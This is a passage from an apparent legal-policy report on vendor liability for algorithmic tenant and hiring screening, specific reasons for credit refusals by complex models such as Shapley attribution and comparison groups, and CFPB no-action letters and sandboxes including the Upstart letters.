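Courts have considered the liability of suppliers mainly in housing and employment. In the most important housing case, Carmen Arroyo applied to move to a larger apartment in Connecticut with her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected Mikhail after the screening product CrimSAFE found a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which was later dropped. Arroyo sued CrimSAFE's supplier, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, arguing that such screening had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

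The claim survived CoreLogic's motion to dismiss in the District of Connecticut but failed after a ten-day trial. The trial judge concluded that the FHA did not apply to CoreLogic. On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit rejected that reasoning but reached the same result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*. The FHA excludes no class of defendant, so a supplier can be liable even though it rents no housing. But the claimant must show that the supplier's conduct directly caused the harm, not just that the harm was foreseeable.

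The court concluded that WinnResidential's choices, rather than CoreLogic's supply of the tool, had led to the refusal. WinnResidential chose which offences counted, how serious they had to be and how far back to look, which for convictions could be any period up to 99 years. It also decided who saw the full report and whether to reject the applicant.

In practice, WinnResidential seems to have exercised less judgement than this suggests. It had told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The appeals court nevertheless found that WinnResidential was applying its own policies and not simply passing on CoreLogic's.

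A Massachusetts case is closer to lending because it concerned a score. SafeRent Solutions, formerly the CoreLogic business, rated prospective tenants partly on their credit history. Tenants with housing vouchers alleged that the score ignored the voucher, which would pay much of their rent, and so put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. In July 2023 a judge allowed the FHA disparate-impact claim against SafeRent to proceed. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting liability, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent body validated the score. A judge approved the settlement in November 2024, leaving open whether SafeRent would have lost at trial.

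### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the companies he had applied to.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed. Federal employment laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not shown that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

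The order distinguished software that participates in a decision from software that mechanically applies a customer's instructions. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) develops this distinction into a test based on how much weight the vendor's output carries. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software automatically rejects people, but not if it only supplies an unscored database. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost always follow them.

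An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but an employer that cannot see how the software works may seem to lack that control. Chang argues that the employer keeps enough control if it can switch off features, overrule results or end the contract. This is reasonable, but customers have similar rights under most service contracts, so the test does little to distinguish agents from ordinary suppliers.

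In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On June 22, 2026, she let claims under California law proceed as well. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on that of its customers, and held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

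Workday is trying to break up the group claims. In filings on November 10, 2026, it argued that each employer switches on and configures the features, so a court would have to examine its role job by job. It also said there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the people who joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday was an agent.

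### How far the cases apply to credit

*Mobley* and the CoreLogic ruling conflict less than their results suggest. Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, whereas the Connecticut judge had heard the evidence. Both courts also asked who had actually made the decision to reject the applicant. If a trial shows that employers configured Workday's tools as thoroughly as WinnResidential configured CrimSAFE, Workday may win too.

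WinnResidential chose the criteria that CrimSAFE applied, while a lender that buys a machine-learning credit score usually chooses only the cut-off. The vendor has already decided which inputs count and how they interact. A court that followed the CoreLogic reasoning could therefore find that the vendor's own policy had caused a refusal, particularly if the lender automatically rejected everyone below the cut-off. But the Second Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it concerned the FHA, so it applies most directly to mortgages.

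For other loans, a claimant would have to show that the vendor was a creditor. ECOA's definition of a creditor does not mention agents, so it lacks the wording that *Mobley* mainly relied on. But Regulation B's phrase about participating in a credit decision is close to Lin's description of software that participates in hiring decisions, and a court could rely on that phrase to reach a similar result.

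Under Chang's test, whether the vendor is a creditor would depend on how each lender uses the score. In FinRegLab's example, a lender decides automatically on high and low scores and reviews those in between, so the vendor's score carries great weight in the automatic decisions and much less in the reviewed ones. Another lender might review every application. The same score could therefore make the vendor a creditor for some applicants and not for others, and the vendor might not know which.

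The change to Regulation B limits what a claimant can gain from *Mobley*, because the claims that survived in that case rest on disparate impact, which the regulation no longer recognises. The change may also mean that nobody is liable for some discrimination in lending. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* recounts that, before the 2024 ruling, Lin asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly supplied a service that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. A bank that did not know about such a filter would have no discriminatory intent. If the vendor were not a creditor, neither firm might be liable under ECOA as the CFPB now reads it.

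### Who has a reason to fix the model

One option is to hold only the lender liable. Applicants would know whom to sue, and regulators already supervise banks. But the lender may be unable to change the model, and may have little reason to pay someone else to. Suppose 50 lenders use the same model, its disparity exposes each lender to $200,000 in expected liability, and the vendor could remove the disparity for $3 million. The fix would save the lenders $10 million in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. They could threaten to switch to a fairer vendor, but only if they had test results that let them compare vendors.

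Chang would place liability on the firm that holds the power to decide. If that is the vendor, it faces the whole $10 million and has good reason to spend the $3 million. Chang argues that this would not cripple the software industry, since staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades. California adopted a comparable approach for employment in October 2025. Its regulations treat a firm as an agent if it performs an employer's traditional functions, including through automated systems. However, a vendor cannot control everything its customers do. If it alone were liable, a bank would have no legal reason to reconsider a cut-off that excluded many more Black applicants than necessary.

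If liability is divided by percentage, the vendor's share could be too small to justify fixing the model. The vendor would still make the $3 million fix if it bore half the liability, an expected $5 million, but not if it bore a quarter, or $2.5 million.

There is not always a correct way to divide responsibility between the vendor and the bank. For example, the current model and cut-off might produce an adverse impact ratio of 0.80. Changing only the model would raise it to 0.88, changing only the cut-off to 0.90, and changing both to 0.95. The model change accounts for 0.08 of the improvement if the vendor makes it first, but only 0.05 if the bank changes the cut-off first.

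A better approach would give each firm specific duties and hold it fully liable for harm caused by neglecting them. The vendor would test its model, search for alternatives and share the results with its customers. The firm that sets the cut-off and the price, whether fintech or bank, would test those choices on its own applicants. An investor would be responsible for the purchase criteria it imposed. Each firm would then have a reason to fix what it controls, and the bank would remain responsible to the applicant for the whole decision.

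This approach creates its own uncertainty if the duties are vague, because each firm can then blame another. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts that *Mobley* will lead to disputes over indemnities and joint liability. Banks can set out many of the duties in their contracts without waiting for a new law, but a small bank may have little power to obtain test results from a vendor with hundreds of other customers.

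## Giving specific reasons for refusals by a complex model

A bank that buys only a score from a vendor may be unable to give refused applicants the specific reasons that US law requires. Lenders must give these reasons whether or not the model disadvantages any group. The law is less clear about how a lender should identify the main reasons when hundreds of inputs interact.

### What a refusal notice must contain

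The main rule is in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. A lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

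The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to credit. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

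If a person also reviews applications, the reasons a lender must give depend on the stage at which the application failed. For example, a lender might automatically reject scores below 600 and have a loan officer review those between 600 and 700. It must give an applicant who scores 580 reasons from the model. If the officer rejects an applicant who scored 650, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review.

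When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to disclose the credit score it used, the key factors that lowered the score, and the agency that supplied the report. The lender must tell applicants that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

These key factors explain the score, whereas the reasons ECOA requires explain the lender's decision, so neither list can replace the other. For example, a short credit history might lower an applicant's bureau score, while the main reason for refusal under the lender's own model might be irregular bank deposits.

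When information comes from a supplier that is not a credit reporting agency, as some alternative data may, FCRA requires the lender to disclose only the nature of the information, and only if the applicant asks in writing. ECOA still requires the lender to give its principal reasons for a refusal, whatever the source of the data.

ECOA does not require lenders to give reasons to applicants who accept a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan or a higher rate. But if the lender, based on a credit report, offered them materially worse terms than many of its other customers get, FCRA generally entitles them to their credit score and the key factors that affected it.

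### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to machine learning. Under the circular, lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and they could not defend themselves by saying they did not understand their own model. According to a footnote, tools for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders had to be able to check the approximation, which might not be possible for some models.

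In a September 2023 circular, later printed in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the checklist in its sample notice if that reason was inaccurate. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Nor would "purchasing history" if a lender had cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped. The lender would probably have to name the type of shop or give similar detail.

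The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day. According to NCLC, it did so because of a general policy against issuing guidance, and did not question any document's content. The withdrawal did not change any legal requirements, because the circulars had imposed none of their own.

| Point | Status after the withdrawal |
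|---|---|
| The lender must give specific, principal reasons | In force, in ECOA and Regulation B |
| "Your score was too low" is insufficient | In force, in Regulation B |
| Reasons must match the factors actually scored | In force, in the official commentary |
| Complexity is no excuse | Withdrawn as guidance, but Regulation B has no exception for complex models |
| The lender must be able to check an approximate explanation | Withdrawn as guidance; arguably follows from the duty to be accurate |
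| "Insufficient projected income" is too vague for a refusal based on profession | Withdrawn as guidance; a court could reach the same view |

The official commentary still contained the rules on giving reasons for refusals in August 2026. The April 2026 amendments to Regulation B apparently did not concern refusal notices, which are not among the three principal subjects listed in Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). The withdrawn circulars may still influence courts. NCLC (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can continue to use such documents in litigation.

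A faulty explanation tool could affect more people than a disparity does. In the earlier example, a lender refused 180,000 people in three years, but only 3,600 could blame their refusal on its choice of model. If the lender's tool often picked the wrong reasons, far more of the 180,000 could complain about their notices, although many would struggle to show that the error had cost them money. FCRA protects a lender from liability under its own notice requirements if the lender can prove it had reasonable procedures for complying, which is one reason to keep records of how the tool performed.

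### Dividing a refusal among the inputs

A lender that uses a scorecard can find its reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for a comparison group. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. If the comparison group averages 45 points for income and the refused applicant got 20, the shortfall is 25. This method does not work for a boosted-tree model, which has no separate points for income.

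One common solution is Shapley attribution, which assigns each model input a share of the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison group's average. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players.

Suppose that a model uses only income and card utilisation, the share of available card credit that a borrower is using. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. Average applicants score 0.70 and the refused applicant scores 0.40, which leaves a gap of 0.30 to explain. The calculation needs four scores:

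1. With the average applicants' income and utilisation, the score is 0.70.
2. With the refused applicant's income and average utilisation, it is 0.60.
3. With average income and the refused applicant's utilisation, it is 0.65.
4. With both of the refused applicant's values, it is 0.40.

The effect of each input depends on which one changes first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of utilisation |
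|---|---|---|
| Income changes first | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Utilisation changes first | 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25 | 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

Income is therefore the main reason for the refusal, and the two contributions add up to the whole gap. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

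N is the full set of inputs, S is a set of inputs that have already changed, and v(S) is the score after those changes. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, change before i.

In the example, low income alone lowers the score by 0.10 and high utilisation alone lowers it by 0.05, but together they lower it by 0.30. Half of that reduction arises only because the applicant has both problems. Shapley attribution divides this extra 0.15 equally between them. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but a different one could give different reasons for the refusal.

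The number of scores doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs require more than a million, and 300 require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so software has to use shortcuts or estimates. It also usually puts the refused applicant's income, for example, into the files of a sample of real applicants and averages the scores. Some of the altered files may describe impossible people, such as someone who earns $20,000 a year and deposits $15,000 of wages every month, and the model's scores for them mean little.

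Overlapping inputs can also hide the main reason. Suppose that income contributes −0.08 and three measures of card borrowing contribute −0.05 each. If the lender lists each input separately, income ranks first, even though card borrowing contributes −0.15 in total. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* suggests treating strongly related inputs as one group, which may make the explanation more accurate and more useful to the applicant.

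### How the comparison group changes the reasons

The lender could instead compare the refused applicant with people it narrowly approved. Suppose this group's average score is 0.55. Replacing only the group's income with the refused applicant's lowers the average to 0.52, replacing only utilisation lowers it to 0.45, and replacing both lowers it to 0.40.

| Comparison group | Starting score | Contribution of income | Contribution of utilisation | Main reason |
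|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicants | 0.70 | −0.175 | −0.125 | Income |
| Barely approved applicants | 0.55 | −0.04 | −0.11 | Utilisation |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows. Income matters less in the second row, perhaps because people who barely qualify tend to have low incomes too.

The law does not settle which group a lender should compare a refused applicant with to find the reasons for the refusal. The commentary on Regulation B allows either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the passing score. It also allows any other method with "substantially similar" results. But both approved methods rely on each factor having its own score, so it is hard to say what counts as similar for a boosted-tree model.

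A notice about this two-input model could list both reasons, since Regulation B does not require a lender to rank them. But if a model has 300 inputs and the notice has room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine which factors the applicant hears about. The order also matters under FCRA, which requires the key factors behind a credit score to be listed in order of importance.

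According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), refusal notices were originally meant to discourage discrimination, help people correct errors and teach them about managing their finances. Different purposes can call for different comparisons. To be approved next time, the applicant would do better to reduce utilisation than to raise income. With the barely approved group's utilisation, their score would rise to 0.52, enough for approval, but with that group's income instead, it would reach only 0.45.

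The comparison with all applicants may be more useful for detecting discrimination. An income requirement, for example, might exclude many people from a protected group. Applicants who barely passed have already met it, so comparing refused applicants only with them could make the requirement look unimportant. A lender free to choose the comparison in each case could also pick whichever gave the less embarrassing reason.

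### Testing explanation tools

A lender needs to know whether its explanation tool has fidelity, meaning that the reasons it produces reflect what the model did. One check is to replace the inputs named in the notice with the comparison group's values and see how far the score rises. Suppose replacing the four named inputs raises an applicant's score from 0.40 to 0.58, while replacing four other inputs chosen at random raises it to 0.43. The named inputs clearly matter. If replacing them had also raised the score only to 0.43, the lender should distrust the tool.

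Consistent explanations are also important. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* warns that retraining a model on new data, or changing its settings, can produce different explanations for the same consumer. A lender can measure this by retraining the model several times and counting how many applicants keep the same main reason for refusal. But consistent explanations may still be wrong, because two explanation tools can share a flaw, and a changed explanation may be correct if the model itself has changed.

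FinRegLab carried out the main public evaluation with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school, and first published the results in April 2022. The updated version, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), covers tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools. The researchers applied them to producing individual notices, managing fair-lending risk and overseeing models in general. They also tested methods for reducing disparities.

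Some explanation tools gave reliable information about important aspects of a model's behaviour, but none performed best at every task. FinRegLab concluded that a lender has to match the tool to the model and the task, and understand the data when interpreting the results. These findings support using explanation tools after testing them, but not assuming that a tool that works on one model will work on another.

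The results are for software from 2022 and 2023, which the companies have probably changed since then. A lender choosing a product now would have to repeat the tests on its own model. FinRegLab thinks its framework could help lenders and regulators adopt more consistent methods, and the framework will probably stay useful longer than any ranking of the tools.

The tests did not settle whether explaining a model afterwards is enough. FinRegLab acknowledges that common techniques cannot precisely map the interactions in the most complex models, so some of the experts it consulted doubted that these models could meet regulators' expectations without limits on their design. Others thought several imperfect analyses could together give an adequate picture. Agreement seemed closer on tree-based models than on neural networks, because lenders have more experience with tree-based models, which can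 also be somewhat less complex.

### Building an interpretable model instead

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a model whose workings it can read directly. An explainable boosting machine, for example, learns a separate curve for each input and adds a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each curve f_i can bend, so the score might rise with utilisation at first and then fall. A pair term f_ij can capture the earlier example, where a missed payment matters more on a card in constant use. A reviewer can plot every curve and pair term.

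Other designs restrict what a boosted-tree model can learn. In a monotonic model, for instance, a rise in income might never lower the score. This restriction can make notices more useful. Suppose a model scores moderate utilisation higher than either extreme, and the lender refuses an applicant who uses almost none of their credit. The notice may give the reason only as "card utilisation". The applicant might assume that it was too high and reduce it further, which would not help. If the score can never fall when utilisation falls, that mistake cannot happen, but the model loses whatever accuracy the more complicated pattern provided.

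Some interpretable models are hard for a layperson to follow. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* distinguishes short rule lists and small decision trees, which lawyers and managers could probably read, from monotonic models that only specialists can interpret. Several of the review's contributors worked for companies that sell modelling or testing tools, so they had a commercial interest in the subject.

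It is still uncertain how much accuracy a lender would lose by using an interpretable model. The scholars cited in that review expect little or no loss, but in December 2023 FinRegLab still wanted more research on the trade-off between constraining a model and explaining it afterwards. A lender can measure the loss on its own data by training a complex model and an interpretable one on the same past loans, setting each cut-off to produce the same expected default losses, and comparing approvals. If the complex model approved 52,000 out of 100,000 applicants and the interpretable one 51,500, the lender would approve 500 fewer applicants in exchange for transparency. It might accept a loss that small, but a loss of 5,000 would be much harder to justify.

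A lender that uses an interpretable model still has to make some choices about the notice. It has to choose a comparison group, because a curve shows how the score changes with income but not whose income to compare the applicant's with. It also has to decide how to divide a pair term between its two inputs. But it can report the model's actual calculations, so it doesn't have to check whether an approximation is accurate.

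### What a regulator could specify

A regulator could remove much of the remaining doubt by naming one comparison group. Barely approved applicants are probably the better choice if the main purpose is to help people qualify next time. The regulator would have to define the group, perhaps as the 5% of approved applicants with the lowest scores. A less restrictive rule would let each lender choose the group, but require it to choose in advance and use the same group for everyone.

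The regulator could also set a fidelity test with a pass mark. For example, the test might require that, in 95% of a sample of refusals, replacing the inputs cited as reasons raises the score more than replacing the same number of other inputs chosen at random. This would give lenders a standard to meet before they used a tool. A comparison group would still have to be chosen, because both explanations in the earlier example identify inputs that affect the score.

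Standard wording would help most with alternative data. Suppose a model counts the days on which an applicant's bank balance fell below $100. The applicant would learn almost nothing from "bank account activity" but could check or change "frequent low bank balances". A regulator could publish acceptable phrases for common inputs and require lenders to indicate whether a value was too high or too low. The examples in the 2023 circular would be a good start, but the CFPB would have to make an exception to its policy against guidance or amend the official commentary.

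From January 1, 2027, Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant could then spot a wrong income figure without knowing how much it had affected the score. But a list of 300 inputs does not show which four mattered most, so a bank in Colorado will still have to work that out for the federal notice.

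## No-action letters, sandboxes, guidance and safe harbours

A regulator can reduce legal uncertainty for a single lender or for the whole industry. It can send one firm a no-action letter, stating that it does not intend to act against a described practice, or admit the firm to a regulatory sandbox to test a product under supervision for a limited time. It can also publish general guidance on what it expects of every firm. A safe harbour protects firms from liability if they meet stated conditions.

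A lender can face claims from several sources, but most of these instruments restrain only the agency that issued them:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it covers | How long it lasts | Effect on private and state suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | At most, the agency that issued it | One firm's product, as the firm described it | Two or three years, unless the agency ends it early | None |
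| CFPB sandbox approval | The CFPB | One firm's product, under named statutes | Two years under the 2025 policy | A defence under those statutes only |
| General guidance | Nobody | Every firm the agency supervises | Until the agency withdraws it | Usually none, though a court may find it persuasive |
| Official rule under ECOA | Every creditor, unless a court strikes it down | Conduct that follows the rule | Until the agency changes it | A defence under ECOA only |

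### The 2017 letter to Upstart

The CFPB adopted its first policy on no-action letters in February 2016. ABA Banking Journal (2016) reported that the agency expected one to three requests a year and planned to grant letters only "rarely". Banking trade groups thought even that estimate might be too high. A letter would be narrow in scope, and the agency did not guarantee to keep a firm's proprietary information confidential.

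Upstart obtained the first letter on September 14, 2017. In it, CFPB staff said they had no present intention to recommend action against Upstart over how ECOA and Regulation B applied to its automated model for unsecured loans. The letter ran for three years, provided Upstart followed a confidential compliance plan.

The letter gave Upstart little legal protection. The CFPB (2017) said that the letter was not an interpretation of the law or a safe harbour, and did not bind the agency. Staff did not intend courts or other regulators to defer to it. They could revoke it at any time, and could recommend action over Upstart's past conduct if the company had supplied inaccurate facts or broken the conditions. A refused applicant or a state attorney general could still sue.

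Upstart nevertheless called the letter very valuable. When it applied for a second one, Upstart (2020) explained that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had declined to specify which results would suggest an unjustified disparate impact. To get the letter, Upstart and the CFPB had to agree on a set of tests. Ryan (2020) reports in *The Big Brain in the Black Box* that Upstart's chief executive told a congressional committee that working out how to measure bias had taken several years. Few small lenders could afford to negotiate for that long.

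### The comparison with a traditional model

The compliance plan required Upstart to compare its model, which used education and employment history as well as credit data, with a hypothetical traditional model. Upstart built the traditional model without machine learning, using an approximation of the variables in credit scores and other ordinary application and credit-file data, such as income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. Upstart also ran fair-lending tests on the traditional model.

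In the plan's fair-lending test, Upstart first checked whether its model produced larger disparities by race, ethnicity, sex or age than the traditional model did. If so, it then checked whether applicants from different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate.

The results appeared in 2019 in the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*:

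| Applicants | Approvals compared with the traditional model |
|---|---|
| All | 27% more |
| Each tested race, ethnicity and sex group | 23% to 29% more |
| Under 25 | 32% more |
| Income below $50,000 | 13% more |
| Credit score of 620 to 660 | About twice as many |

Average annual rates on approved loans were 16% lower under Upstart's model than under the traditional model, and 15% to 17% lower within each race, ethnicity and sex group. Upstart reported a reduction of 3.57 percentage points for 2018, which implies average rates of roughly 22% under the traditional model and 19% under its own. The differences grew in 2019, when Upstart's model produced 44% more approvals and rates 4.79 points lower. The CFPB reported no disparities for minority, female and older applicants that called for further analysis under the plan.

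The CFPB published each group's percentage gain but not its approval rate, so these figures do not show how large the disparities were. Gains of between 23% and 29% leave the groups' relative approval rates almost unchanged. If the traditional model had an adverse impact ratio of 0.80, Upstart's would be between 0.76 and 0.84. If the traditional ratio was 0.60, Upstart's would be between 0.57 and 0.63, and the plan might still have required no further analysis.

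The civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax, which later became an independent monitor of Upstart's lending, objected to this kind of comparison. It argued that testing should not treat traditional models as "grandfathered benchmarks", because traditional credit scores already disadvantage people of colour. It also pointed out that a new model can approve more people in every group and still widen the gap. For example, if approval rates rise from 40% to 52% for white applicants and from 30% to 36% for Black applicants, both groups gain but the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.69.

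### What one volunteer can show

The Upstart results are evidence that a machine-learning model with alternative data can approve many more people than a simple model does, without greatly changing the groups' relative chances of approval, but they are poor evidence of what would happen at another lender.

Upstart chose to apply for the no-action letter and agreed to let the CFPB publish the highlights. A firm that expects embarrassing results has good reason to avoid both. If ten firms had similar models and five of those models widened disparities, the regulator might hear only from the other five firms. As with its 2025 figures, Upstart ran the simulations itself, and the CFPB did not replicate them. A bank whose customers have long credit histories would probably gain less.

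The comparison changed both the data and the method, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from machine learning. A lender that wanted to apply a boosted-tree model to ordinary credit reports would learn little from it. FinRegLab's later study, which tested the two changes separately, is more useful to such a lender.

It is even harder to tell what the letter achieved. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) noted that Upstart became a market leader after receiving it, although other companies had similar models. Upstart went public in December 2020, soon after its second letter, and arranged 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. Outsiders had apparently taken the letter as an official endorsement. But Upstart had been lending since 2014, three years before the first letter, and its volume was still growing rapidly in 2025, three years after the second one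 ended. The letter may have helped with investors and partner banks, but Upstart did not need it to use the model.

### How the second letter ended

In 2017, CFPB staff had only stated their intentions. In the second letter, dated November 30, 2020, the CFPB promised not to make supervisory findings or bring an enforcement action against Upstart for discrimination under ECOA while the letter was in effect. The promise also covered the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In return, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), Upstart had to do the following during the 36-month term: test its model regularly for adverse impact and for accuracy within each group, research less discriminatory alternatives, give the CFPB access to the code it used for the tests, and notify the agency before making significant changes.

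That last condition led to the letter's termination. On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model, and the agency asked for more time to review them. Upstart wanted to respond quickly to market changes, so instead of waiting, it asked the agency to shorten the letter's term. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and did so in June 2022.

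The CFPB used the termination order to correct any impression that it had approved Upstart's model. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the agency's statement that it "has not performed the analysis necessary" to determine whether the model violated ECOA. After nearly five years of letters and regular reports, neither Upstart nor its competitors knew whether the CFPB considered the model lawful.

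Any letter that describes a particular model will have this problem if the model changes often. Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in about six years, or one every eight months, and by 2020 the model used more than 800 variables. At that pace, a lender would go through four or five versions during a three-year letter. If each review took three months, the lender would spend more than a third of its time waiting to use a model it had already built.

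#### The private monitorship

Upstart's independent monitor ran into the same difficulty. Upstart had agreed to the monitorship with two nonprofits, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, after critics raised concerns about its use of educational data. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) reported an initial finding of no significant price disparities for any protected group. According to Relman Colfax, by September 2022 the monitor had identified what would probably have been a viable less discriminatory model, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete.

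The monitor also found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. This finding does not contradict the 2019 results, because the monitor examined later versions of the model and rejected the traditional model as a benchmark. The disparities alone do not prove a violation, which would also depend on whether a suitable alternative existed.

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on an alternative model. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* reports that Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its alternative model, arguing that it lost too much accuracy. Upstart proposed another, which the monitor did not validate, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without an agreement. The two sides had data, expertise and several years of cooperation, but no regulator had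 told them how much accuracy a lender must give up.

### The CFPB's policy since 2022

The CFPB let its policies on no-action letters and sandboxes lapse on September 30, 2022. ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022) reported the agency's view that the policies had failed to encourage innovation that benefited consumers. ICBA, a trade group for community banks, had supported the policies.

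In January 2025 the CFPB introduced stricter policies on no-action letters. It would no longer give a letter on any topic to only one firm, and it would invite an applicant's competitors to apply. Applications would go on a public docket for 60 days of comment. A letter would last two years, and the recipient could not advertise it. Any material change to the product would cancel the letter unless the agency had approved an amendment. But a recipient that kept to the terms would generally be safe from later CFPB action over conduct the letter covered, even if the agency ended the letter early.

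These conditions prevent a letter from giving one firm an advantage over its rivals. But a firm that pays lawyers and statisticians to prepare the first application would share the benefit with competitors that had paid much less. Every lender would therefore prefer another to go first, which is Lang's point about test cases. The policy also required applicants to prove that their product met an unmet consumer need, and better access to the applicant's own product did not count. A lender whose model merely approved more people might have struggled to qualify.

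The sandbox policy offered stronger protection than a no-action letter. Under the CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), the agency would conclude that the described parts of a product complied with the law. ECOA protects a firm from liability when it acts in good faith in line with such an approval. The policy also states that an approval cannot bind states or private plaintiffs. This probably means that an approval would not stop anyone from suing, but the lender could use it as a defence to an ECOA claim.

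But to grant an approval, the CFPB would have to complete the legal and statistical analysis that it never completed for Upstart. It had granted an approval under the earlier policy to Payactiv, which advances people part of their wages, but then found evidence that Payactiv was presenting the approval to customers as an endorsement. Payactiv asked to end the approval in June 2022, after the CFPB warned that it might terminate it.

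Both January 2025 policies were in force for about four months before the CFPB withdrew them, along with other documents, on May 12, 2025 (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). The agency said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. But according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), it would reissue a document only if it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens.

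A lender might argue that a no-action letter meets that test. President Trump's Executive Order 14405 of May 19, 2026 also told federal financial regulators to remove unnecessary barriers for fintech firms (Money Laundering News, *Executive Order Signals Federal Shift on Fintech Regulation*, 2026). The order gave them 180 days to act, until November 15 (Federal Register, 2026). It mentions no-action letters among the items that regulators could amend to simplify applications for bank charters and licences, but simpler applications would not help a lender that is unsure whether its model is lawful.

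As of early December 2026, the CFPB did not appear to have announced a replacement for either policy. It could still decide not to pursue a particular firm, and could presumably say so in a letter, but a lender would not know what to submit or how the agency would judge the submission.

### Do sandboxes help firms?

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from Britain, where the FCA opened the first one. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied whether joining it helped fintech firms raise money. Firms that join a sandbox are not a random sample and might have attracted investors anyway. But because firms entered at different times, the researchers could compare the change in funding at firms that had just entered with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet entered.

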